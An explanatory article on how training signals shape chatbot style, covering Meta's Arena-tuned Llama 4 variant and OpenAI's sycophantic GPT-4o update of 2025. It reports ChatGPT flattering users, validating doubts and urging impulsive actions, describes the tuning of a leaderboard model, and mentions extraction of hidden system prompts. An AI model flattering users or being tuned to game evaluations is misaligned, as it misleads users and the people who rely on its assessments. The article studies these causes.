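# Documented cases where changes in a chatbot's style were traced to known training signals

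## How training shapes a chatbot's style, and what counts as tracing a change

A chatbot's style is the manner of its answers, as distinct from their content. It includes how long the answers are, how much they use lists, bold type and emoji, which words recur, and how readily they agree with the user. Styles differ between chatbots, and a chatbot's style can change overnight when its developer updates it. Users notice, and many guess what the training rewarded, but usually nobody outside the company can check. Since April 2025, developers have disclosed a cause in a few cases. These include a period of sycophancy in ChatGPT (flattery, agreement or validation that compromises accuracy or the user's interests), frequent mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's later answers, and the dense prose of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026.

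### From base model to chatbot

Training begins with a base model, a network that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model does little besides continue text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* illustrates this with a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

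Post-training turns this text predictor into a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. Any score used this way is a reward signal, even a simple check that a sum is right.

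For qualities that no simple check can measure, developers build a reward model. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) explained that its trainers had ranked several alternative answers to the same message, and that the company had trained reward models on those rankings. The usual formula, which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, also used, turns two scores into a probability:

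P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, raters should pick A about 73% of the time. The score reflects whatever influenced the raters, including things they would never have given as a reason. During reinforcement learning, Singhal and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, which is common practice. The penalty helps preserve some of the style of the example answers used in SFT, even as the reward signals move the model away from it.

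The effect is easy to see when a developer has released the model at both stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints two answers to the question of what that technique is. The model trained with SFT alone wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. The other version had also been trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Its answer gave much the same information, but with numbered points, bold headings and lists of applications and challenges. That answer was also longer, although the DPO stage included a control on length.

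### Reward signals and their weights

Developers usually combine several training signals. OpenAI mentions correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answer, and says the weight given to each shapes the result. In the simplest case, the total reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

In a hypothetical example of what a weight does, a user asks a chatbot for its opinion on a shaky plan to open a café. One signal scores the reply's accuracy, and the other predicts whether the user will press thumbs-up. The weight on accuracy stays at 1 while the weight on approval changes.

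| Candidate answer | Accuracy | Approval | Total with approval weighted 0.2 | Total with approval weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.50 |

The frank answer scores higher under the first set of weights and the flattering one under the second, with the ranking changing at an approval weight of 0.6. Group relative policy optimisation, a common algorithm, then subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total and divides by the spread of the group's totals. With two answers in the group, the higher-scoring answer is reinforced almost equally whether it leads by 0.2 or by 0.01, so a small change in the weights can change a chatbot's style substantially over many thousands of prompts.

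Neither signal in this example scores flattery directly. If the developer leaves the weight on approval at 0.2 and cuts the weight on accuracy from 1 to 0.3, the flattering answer also wins, by 0.36 to 0.35. A user who sees only the flattery therefore cannot tell which weight changed.

In one experiment in *SAW* (2026), an AI judge scored summaries from 0 to 10 for quality and again for conciseness, and the baseline method added the two scores. In real training, signals often rise and fall together, so a signal's covariance with the total depends on more than its own weight. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) calculates this covariance for the case where a developer first puts all signals on a common scale. It equals the signal's own weight plus every other weight multiplied by the correlation between the two signals. For example, if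 accuracy has a weight of 1, length has a weight of 0.3, and their correlation is 0.5, the covariance with the total is 1.15 for accuracy and 0.8 for length, much closer than the chosen weights. The paper notes that whether this counts as a distortion depends on what the developer meant the weight to apply to.

Giving one dimension of quality extra weight in the reward can also fail to improve it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained two language models to write process models, formal descriptions of a workflow, and gave extra weight to one dimension of quality at a time. With the smaller model, Llama 3.1, the weighted rewards failed to improve the dimension they emphasised. With Qwen 2.5, every weighted version shifted towards better pragmatic quality and worse syntax, whichever dimension had the extra weight. Inferring the weights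 from these outputs would therefore have given the wrong answer in some runs.

### Other sources of a style

A difference in style that appears after reinforcement learning can come from the text a model was trained on earlier, not only from the reward signal. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of models whose developers published the data and code along with the weights, compares two early base models under the same kind of reinforcement learning on mathematics. One model's answers grew longer, while those of the other, whose training text had contained too little worked reasoning, stayed about the same length.

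A model can also pick up style by imitating its training examples. For the SFT stage of its chat model, the *Olmo 3* team replaced older example answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. The new model can learn a mannerism from those answers even if training never rewards it. Developers also edit the examples by hand or with filters. In a chapter on character training, the part of post-training meant to shape a model's personality and style, Lambert describes how they remove stock openings such as "Certainly". He adds that the public literature had barely explored character training as of mid-2026, so outsiders know little about it.

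Some changes in style don't involve changing the network's weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation, and a new one can change the tone of every answer. OpenAI used one as a stopgap against the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 before it restored the older model. Style also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely word, and on reasoning settings, which control how much working it does before it answers. Researchers can turn a trait such as sycophancy up or down by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, a technique that Lambert also covers.

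The last source is the choice of which model to release.

### Rewarding a trait and selecting a model that has it

A developer usually trains several candidates and ships one. The *Olmo 3* team ranked its final checkpoints (saved versions of the model) by average benchmark score, then looked at answer length, then ran "vibe tests", in which people talk to the model and judge it by feel. Companies with large user bases also run A/B tests, giving some users the new version and others the old one and comparing their reactions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, one GPT-4o candidate did well in such tests because users came back more often.

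Developers can also select models using Arena, a public leaderboard (earlier called Chatbot Arena and LMArena) that ranks models by users' blind votes between two answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes developers who submitted many private variants and could choose to publish only the best. Meta submitted 27 before Llama 4. In the paper's simulation, submitting more variants raises the expected top score even though their average quality stays the same.

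Picking a winner this way differs from rewarding the winning trait in training. The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to somebody who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to manage it does speak French. Bob puts the sentence on a poster, and the first passer-by looks up the translation. In the essay's numerical example, 10% of models are sound, and a test for dangerous models passes 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones, so half of the models that pass are sound. That holds when the test is only used to pick among finished models. If the developer trains against an easily gamed test, the share probably stays near 10%.

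Selection and training also affect style differently. Selection finds a trait that one of the candidates already had, and brings along everything else about that candidate. Training on a score can create the trait, or carry it further than any candidate had it, in whichever form most easily raises the score. Singhal and colleagues compared the two on a small scale, using single answers. On a set of questions with human ratings, their supervised fine-tuned model's answers averaged 100 tokens. Picking the longest of eight attempts raised the average to 141, and simulated raters preferred the result to an ordinary answer only 48% of the time. Training the model with a reward for approaching a target length gave shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, but these won 56% of the time, so the training had evidently changed more than length.

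The distinction between training on a score and using it to choose between candidates is not always clear in practice. According to the essay, developers use the scores of past candidates to decide what to try next, and many rounds of this come close to training on the score. If a company says only that it "optimised for" some measure, readers can't tell which of the two it did.

### Grades of evidence

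An inference from outputs alone is a conclusion about a model's training based only on what the model writes. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) showed that a classifier can identify with very high accuracy which model produced a text, but this does not explain why the model writes as it does.

Take an invented chatbot that starts to end its answers with a question. A user who concludes that the developer rewards long conversations has made an inference from outputs alone. If the developer then speaks up, the evidence can have one of three grades:

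- A stated cause is one that the developer names without publishing the evidence. A release note blames a new engagement score for the questions and leaves it there.
- A shown cause comes with measurements that link the signal to the style. The developer reports that the engagement score rated the version with a closing question higher in 80% of otherwise identical pairs.
- A tested cause is one that somebody has removed or varied by itself, with a measured change in the behaviour. The developer retrains the chatbot without the engagement score, and the share of answers that end in a question falls from 40% to 5%.

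The grades are based only on public evidence, so a stated cause may well be correct, and the company may have measurements it never released. With a shown cause, the signal may favour the trait even though most of the trait came from elsewhere, such as the SFT examples.

*Olmo 3* reports a tested cause of a change in answer length. In the Olmo 3 team's DPO pairs, the better-rated answer tended to be longer, and in a fifth of the pairs judged by a GPT model it was longer by 538 tokens or more. The team filtered the conversational pairs so that the two answers differed by at most 100 tokens. The trained model's answers became substantially shorter, though its mathematics scores at that stage fell somewhat. The team could run this test because it controlled the whole pipeline, and outsiders can examine it because the team published the data. Someone who studies a commercial chatbot from its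 answers has neither control of the pipeline nor access to the training data.

### What researchers knew before 2025

By 2025, preference training was already known to lengthen answers. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI called the model "excessively verbose" and stated a partial cause, which was that trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. A year later Singhal and colleagues measured the effect. On their question-answering data, reinforcement learning raised the average answer from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward was independent of length. When they replaced the reward model with a score based on length alone, the resulting model still beat the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% with the real reward model. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that human voters, GPT-4 and many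 reward models favoured lists and bold type. GPT-4 also favoured emoji, but the human voters did not. In some 50,000 Arena votes, the winning answer averaged 192 words and the losing one 160. When a chatbot became wordy or effusive in 2025, or used more bullet points, people who followed the field could therefore guess that raters liked the style and that training had reinforced it.

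## The Llama 4 variant tuned for the Arena leaderboard (April 2025)

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, two language models whose weights anyone could download. Its announcement said that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it in second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software developer Simon Willison reported the ranking the same day in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025), then added a correction because the model on the leaderboard was not the Maverick that Meta had released.

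Meta's own materials had described the version on Arena as "optimized for conversationality", though not prominently. TechCrunch reported this first, according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Users also noticed that the Maverick they could download lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in the leaderboard battles, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

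At that point, at least two things other than training could have explained the gap. Meta might have given the Arena version a different system prompt. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that testers found large differences even when they used the system prompt that Meta recommended. This rules out the recommended prompt, but not an unpublished one. Faulty hosting could also have caused the gap. On 7 April Ahmed Al-Dahle of Meta acknowledged reports of mixed quality across the services that ran the new models, and said he expected the problems to take several days to fix. In one such failure, Willison had seen Scout repeat the same two words until it ran out of space. Bugs like that can make a model incoherent, but they are unlikely to make it use fewer emoji.

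Arena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison reprinted. It published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental model, including the answers and the voters' choices. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy didn't match what Arena expected of developers. Arena promised to revise the policy and add the released version of Maverick to the leaderboard.

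The released model entered the leaderboard with a score of about 1273. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place on 11 April. It was in 35th place around the end of the month, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

### How the answers differed

Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in how developers evaluate models, says that when a user asked the experimental version for the time, it produced several bulleted options with bold text and emoji and never answered the question. This example illustrates the complaints, but it is weak evidence of how the model usually behaved, because a critic can find a bad answer from any model.

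*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) systematically compared the experimental model's answers, taken from the battles Arena had published, with the released Maverick's answers to the same prompts. For each of 40 traits, an AI annotator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled which answer in each pair showed more of the trait, or marked the trait as not applicable.

They report the result as a "strength" between −1 and 1, which is the share of all pairs in which the experimental model showed more of the trait, minus the share in which the released model did. A strength of 0.97 for verbosity therefore means that the experimental model gave the wordier answer in at least 97% of pairs. They calculate strength by multiplying the share of pairs in which the annotator saw a difference by the agreement beyond chance. Here that agreement equals 2a − 1, where a is the share of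 those differing pairs in which the experimental model showed more of the trait.

Findeis and colleagues also applied the method to 10,000 Arena conversations from June to August 2024, this time comparing the answers voters preferred with the ones they rejected. The table shows both results.

| Trait of the answer | Experimental Maverick against released Maverick | Preferred against rejected answers, Arena 2024 |
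|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| More formal language | −0.37 | 0.03 |
| More concise | −0.75 | −0.09 |

The first column shows clearly that the two models wrote differently. An AI annotator can misjudge a trait, but when the team changed annotators in a comparison of other models, the difference between two model families on a single trait typically moved by about 0.1, and by 0.54 at most. A shift of 0.54 would still leave the top five rows clearly positive. Two of the researchers also labelled 101 pairs of ordinary Arena answers by hand. Where both they and the annotator saw a difference in wordiness, they agreed on which answer was wordier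 95% of the time.

The second column shows that voters preferred longer answers, picking the wordier one about 58% of the time, and mildly preferred bold type. More surprisingly, personal pronouns and active engagement, two of the experimental model's most exaggerated traits, had almost no relation to the votes. Voters also slightly favoured answers that kept to the requested format, which the experimental model did less often than the released one.

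A trait can be conspicuous in a tuned model without being one that raters reward. It may come along with another trait, such as a chatty tone. Emoji are the clearest example. They were what many users noticed first about the Llama 4 variant, but their strength in the 2024 Arena votes was 0.00. Those votes contain little evidence either way, because the annotator saw a difference in emoji use in only about 2% of the pairs, and voters' tastes could have changed by the following spring.

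### From votes to a score

Arena turns its users' votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. The formula is the one used to train reward models, with a single number for each chatbot instead of one for each answer. On Arena's scale it reads:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

The computer searches for the scores that best predict all the recorded votes. Unlike a plain average of wins, these scores account for the strength of opponents, and they can be used to compare two models that were never matched against each other.

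The experimental Maverick scored 1417 and the released model 1273, a difference of 144 points. If the two had met on Arena, the Elo formula predicts that voters would have chosen the experimental one in about 70% of battles, leaving ties aside (1 / (1 + 10^(−144/400)) ≈ 0.70).

This is an estimate based on two scores from different dates. Arena calculated 1417 before the launch and 1273 about a week after it, using different votes and a slightly different set of opponents. The estimate also assumes that a model's strength carries over from one opponent to the next, although a model could do well against terse opponents and badly against chatty ones.

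Chance matters less. In an early April leaderboard snapshot on Hugging Face, a model with 3,000 votes has an uncertainty interval of +9 to −10 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 5. If both Mavericks had received that many votes, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, and the expected win rate would lie between about 68% and 71%.

Voters chose the experimental model considerably more often, though far from always. We can't tell from the score alone how much of its lead came from style.

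### Style control and sentiment control

Arena already had a method for studying that question, called style control. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) introduced it to investigate why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The method extends the calculation that produces Arena's scores.

That calculation is a logistic regression. For each battle, the data record which model appeared on the left, which on the right, and whether the left one won. Each model has a coefficient β for its strength, and the probability that the left model wins is σ(β_left − β_right), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Arena then rescales the coefficients into the four-digit scores on its leaderboard.

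Li and colleagues measured four features of each answer, which were its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. They added the differences between the two answers to the equation:

P(left wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and its coefficient γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The regression estimates the βs and γs together from all the battles. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the sum of the two lengths. A 20-token difference therefore gives a z of 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20.

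Suppose, for illustration, that the coefficient for length is 0.5 and that one model always writes three times as much as its opponents. Its z is then (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so length adds 0.25 to its log-odds of winning, or about 43 points on Arena's scale. Style control attributes those points to length instead of including them in the model's score.

Length had a much larger effect than the three formatting features. When the regression controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose.

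When Llama 4 appeared, the experimental Maverick fell only from second place to fifth under style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, according to The Decoder. If those features had accounted for the whole difference between the two Mavericks, the adjustment should have moved the experimental one down towards the thirties, where the released model ended up. Ranks are a crude measure, and style control also reorders the other models, but something else about the experimental model evidently appealed to voters too.

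Later in April 2025, Arena introduced sentiment control, which adds features to the same regression to account for tone. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each conversation and rated the tone of the chatbot's side on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Arena instructed it to ignore the user's messages and the subject, so a cheerful answer about a funeral would still count as cheerful. Arena also counted the emoji in each answer.

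When Arena controlled for length, formatting, tone and emoji, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which wrote more neutrally, rose. Arena then dropped the formatting controls and kept only those for tone and emoji. A positive tone was still strongly associated with winning, so its apparent effect wasn't just a by-product of bullet points and bold type.

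Arena also published simple win rates for each pair of tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributed to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and are disappointed when it declines.

Findeis and colleagues found a strength of only 0.03 for enthusiasm in the 2024 votes. Much of the apparent conflict with Arena's 64% arises because strength counts every pair, including the large majority in which the annotator detected no difference in enthusiasm. In the 18% where it did detect one, voters chose the more enthusiastic answer about 58% of the time, fairly close to Arena's figure. Enthusiasm had little influence on the old leaderboard because answers seldom differed in it. A model that was enthusiastic in nearly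 every answer could benefit far more often.

A win rate of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, but it doesn't show how many of the experimental Maverick's 144 points came from a very positive tone. Its opponents weren't always neutral, and the simple win rates don't control for length, formatting or answer quality.

Arena's researchers acknowledge a related weakness of the regression in both of their posts. The data are observational, so nobody assigned styles to answers at random. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The coefficient for length then includes some of the effect of being correct, and style control subtracts too much from the score of a model that is both thorough and correct. The error can also go the other way, because the effect of any style the features don't measure,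 such as jokes or flattery, stays in the model's score as if it were substance.

The problem is worse for a model like the experimental Maverick. It was longer and more effusive than its sibling in nearly every answer, so its battles contain few short, plain answers that could show how well it did without the style. The regression therefore estimates the effect of style mainly from other models' battles, on the assumption that the effect is the same for Maverick. Li and colleagues wanted to run randomised trials to get around such problems. In this case, a trial could have shown voters plain and effusive versions of the same Maverick answer.

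Surge AI's staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer confidently but wrongly stated that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The 52% figure is harder to interpret because it depends on Surge AI's own judgement of which answer was better.

### Choosing the best of 27 variants

Meta's high score could also have come partly from choosing among the 27 private variants it had tested on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, identified these variants by sampling battles between January and March 2025 and working out which developers were behind the anonymous names. Another 16 Meta variants were on Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks.

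A commenter on the blog TheZvi had already argued that Meta had probably entered seven or more models, citing a Reddit thread about possible Llama 4 prototypes. The commenter was right about the practice, but the actual number was higher than seven.

If all 27 variants were equally good, their measured scores would differ only by chance. Assuming those scores are normally distributed, the highest would be on average about 2.0 standard errors above the mean. With a standard error of 5 points at 3,000 votes, luck alone would therefore add about 10 points to the top score. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so four times as many votes would halve this gain.

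| Votes per variant | Standard error | Expected gain from picking the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 2,000 | 6 points | 12 points |
| 200 | 19 points | 39 points |
| 15 | 71 points | 141 points |

Luck in choosing the top-scoring variant probably explains no more than 12 points of the 144-point gap. It could explain the whole gap only if Meta had chosen after about 15 votes per variant and Arena had then published that score unchanged, but at the time Arena announced the scores of models tested before release only after 2,000 votes. If a developer picks a winner after 200 votes and then collects 1,800 more, the new votes are unbiased and reduce the gain from luck from 39 points to about 4.

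LMArena, which operates the Arena, made the same argument in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the gain at around 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. This agrees with the method above, since the best of 50 lies about 2.25 standard errors above the mean. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 points from only 10 variants in its summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in its description of the simulation. LMArena objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew scores, and that this width determined the result.

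The objection is sound for gains that come from luck. But the Cohere team also wanted to model a developer whose variants really differ, and in that case the result depends on the width. They ran two small tests on Arena. Two identical copies of their Aya-Vision-8B model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. LMArena replied that the uncertainty intervals overlapped, as expected for identical models. Two different candidates for Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

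The best of 27 variants should score about two standard deviations above their average, so selection alone could produce a 144-point lead only if the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of around 70. Ordinary late candidates for the same release would hardly vary that much. They might if Meta had deliberately made some of them chattier, but then the selection would have favored a style that tuning had created. Meta has not said whether the released Maverick was one of the 27.

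LMArena defended the testing itself, arguing that a good leaderboard should help developers find their best model and that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had gathered 2,000 new votes. In an earlier reply, LMArena had emphasised that it published scores only for the model a developer released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that a developer could still choose which model to release according to its score and keep the others secret. The assurance also hadn't held for Llama 4, since the score of 1417 belonged to a model that Meta never released for download.

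### What Meta said about the cause

Zuckerberg gave the most direct explanation in his interview with Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg*. He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick to reach the top of Arena, while the released model had "no tuning for that at all". This confirmed what many users had guessed from the emoji and the long answers.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in an interview with the Financial Times, saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results" (quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*). LeCun was leaving to found his own company and, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, was highly critical of Meta's AI division in the same interview. But he had little room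 to exaggerate on this point, because the Arena score in the announcement came from a separate model. His remark covers which model Meta entered for each test but not how the company trained them.

"Tuned for Arena" could mean several things. Meta's engineers could have used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on cheerful, heavily formatted answers, direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers, or reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on Arena votes or similar votes from their own raters. They might also have added a special system prompt. Any of these could produce long answers with emoji, so the outputs don't show which one Meta used.

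Arena data were available to developers who served their own models there, because they received the prompts users sent to those models. Serving more variants brings in more prompts. When the Cohere team went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, it raised the proportion of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the same training would win human votes. The result makes training on Arena data a plausible method, but there is no public evidence that Meta used it.

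The experimental Maverick's style therefore has a stated cause, but a vague one. Meta named a goal, doing well with Arena's voters, but never published the reward signal or the training data. If Zuckerberg's account is complete, the two Mavericks come close to providing a tested cause, since they are the same model with and without the tuning. That depends on nothing else having differed between them, and Meta hasn't released the experimental weights or described the training in enough detail for anyone to check.

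Outsiders still had far more evidence than they do for a typical chatbot update, when users see only the new answers. They could compare the Arena variant with the released model on identical prompts, and they could read the Arena voters' choices. This evidence showed that the two models differed in style and that voters generally favoured the variant's length and warm tone. It couldn't show that Meta had rewarded any particular feature, and the older votes give little reason to think it rewarded emoji or personal pronouns.

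Zuckerberg also told Patel that optimising too much for Arena had "led us astray", because it hadn't produced the version that people used most or rated best in Meta's own assistant. He said the company would in future go mainly by what its own users valued. OpenAI was already collecting its users' reactions in A/B tests of a new GPT-4o, which it released later that April.

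## The flattering GPT-4o update and OpenAI's explanation (April and May 2025)

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and published few details. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

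Over the weekend, users began to complain about flattery. In a Reddit example that Willison reprinted, a user asked ChatGPT about a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and, according to the user, recommended investing $30,000. Others noticed the same tone in ordinary work. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, the journalist Goldman (2025) writes that when she asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, ChatGPT called her material "absolutely pivotal" and praised her "great instincts".

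People tend to share the most absurd answers, so these examples can't show how often ChatGPT flattered its users. But OpenAI didn't dispute that the chatbot's behaviour had changed. The company later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

On Sunday 27 April, Altman admitted that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", in a post that Willison quotes. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. By Tuesday afternoon free users had the older model back, and Altman hoped paying users would get it later that day, according to Fortune. OpenAI published a short explanation that Tuesday and a much longer one on Friday 2 May.

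### What outsiders guessed that week

Many outsiders reasonably blamed the system prompt at first. On Monday Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher at OpenAI, announced the overnight fix and said the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison asked whether anyone had saved the prompts from before and after. Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for tricking chatbots into revealing their hidden instructions, had both. The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

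According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, this comparison showed exactly what OpenAI had changed to return ChatGPT to normal. Willison, however, wrote on 30 April that OpenAI hadn't confirmed that removing the line about the user's vibe was part of the fix. Since OpenAI hadn't denied it either, he had decided to believe it.

This guess rested on the text of both prompts and a statement from an employee, more direct evidence than any other guess had that week, but it was wrong. Willison later added a correction, writing that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase didn't cause the problem and that other observers reported the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

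Pliny's two prompts came from before and after the fix, so comparing them showed how OpenAI had responded to the flattery. To find a cause in the prompt, outsiders would have needed a copy from before 24 April. The new prompt reduced the flattery, but that doesn't show that the old prompt caused it, because an instruction not to flatter can suppress a habit that came from training. OpenAI's longer post didn't address McLaughlin's remark, and the two are still hard to reconcile.

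Other people suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to keep users talking. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user thought this more likely than the company's explanation that it had tried to improve the model's personality. The user based this on the flattery itself and an assumption about what the company wanted.

The software engineer Goedecke published the most detailed guess about the causes in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* on 28 April, a day before OpenAI's first post. He named three. One was that training rewards a model when users press thumbs-up, which flattery encourages them to do. Another was that developers tune their models for leaderboards such as Arena. He based both on how the industry generally works.

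Goedecke's third cause was memory, which lets ChatGPT use what it has stored about a user from earlier conversations. He relied on a post by the technology executive Mikhail Parakhin. Parakhin recalled that "we" had first planned to let users see the profiles a chatbot kept of them, but people were offended by notes such as "has narcissistic tendencies". The developers hid the profiles, and Parakhin wrote that this was the reason for the "extreme sycophancy" training. Goedecke treated this as an insider's disclosure, but Parakhin had run Bing at Microsoft, so his "we" may not have meant OpenAI.

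By 1 May, two researchers had pointed to training in general terms, without claiming to know what had changed in April. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University told Goldman that fully solving sycophancy would need substantial changes to how developers train models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that telling a model not to flatter might only teach it to avoid obvious flattery.

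### OpenAI's explanation

In a short post on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and said it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

In a more specific post on 2 May, OpenAI explained that its engineers test many small adjustments to the training process independently and then combine them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others". Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

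OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, among other changes. It believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and that this had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

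Much of the press coverage gave a simpler explanation. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025), for instance, reported that the problem seemed to come from incorporating the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but left out the combination of changes that is central to OpenAI's account.

OpenAI didn't say what its primary signal measured, how much weight the thumbs signal had, or how fresher data could make a model more flattering. But adding a signal can weaken an existing one, even if the developer doesn't change the old signal's weight. Group relative policy optimisation, for example, takes the difference between each answer's total reward and the group's average, then divides it by the standard deviation of the group's totals. If a new signal varies as much as the old one and is unrelated to it, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √2 ≈ 1.41, and the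 old signal's effect on each update falls by about 29%. OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used, but other methods that rescale the total reward have a similar effect.

The invented café example from the first section can also show how two changes might be harmless separately but harmful together. The frank answer scored 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and the flattering answer scored 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose accuracy starts with a weight of 1 and approval with 0.4. One engineer raises the weight on approval, and another makes a change that happens to reduce how much accuracy counts.

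| Version | Weight on accuracy | Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.4 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| More approval | 1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Diluted accuracy | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Both changes | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

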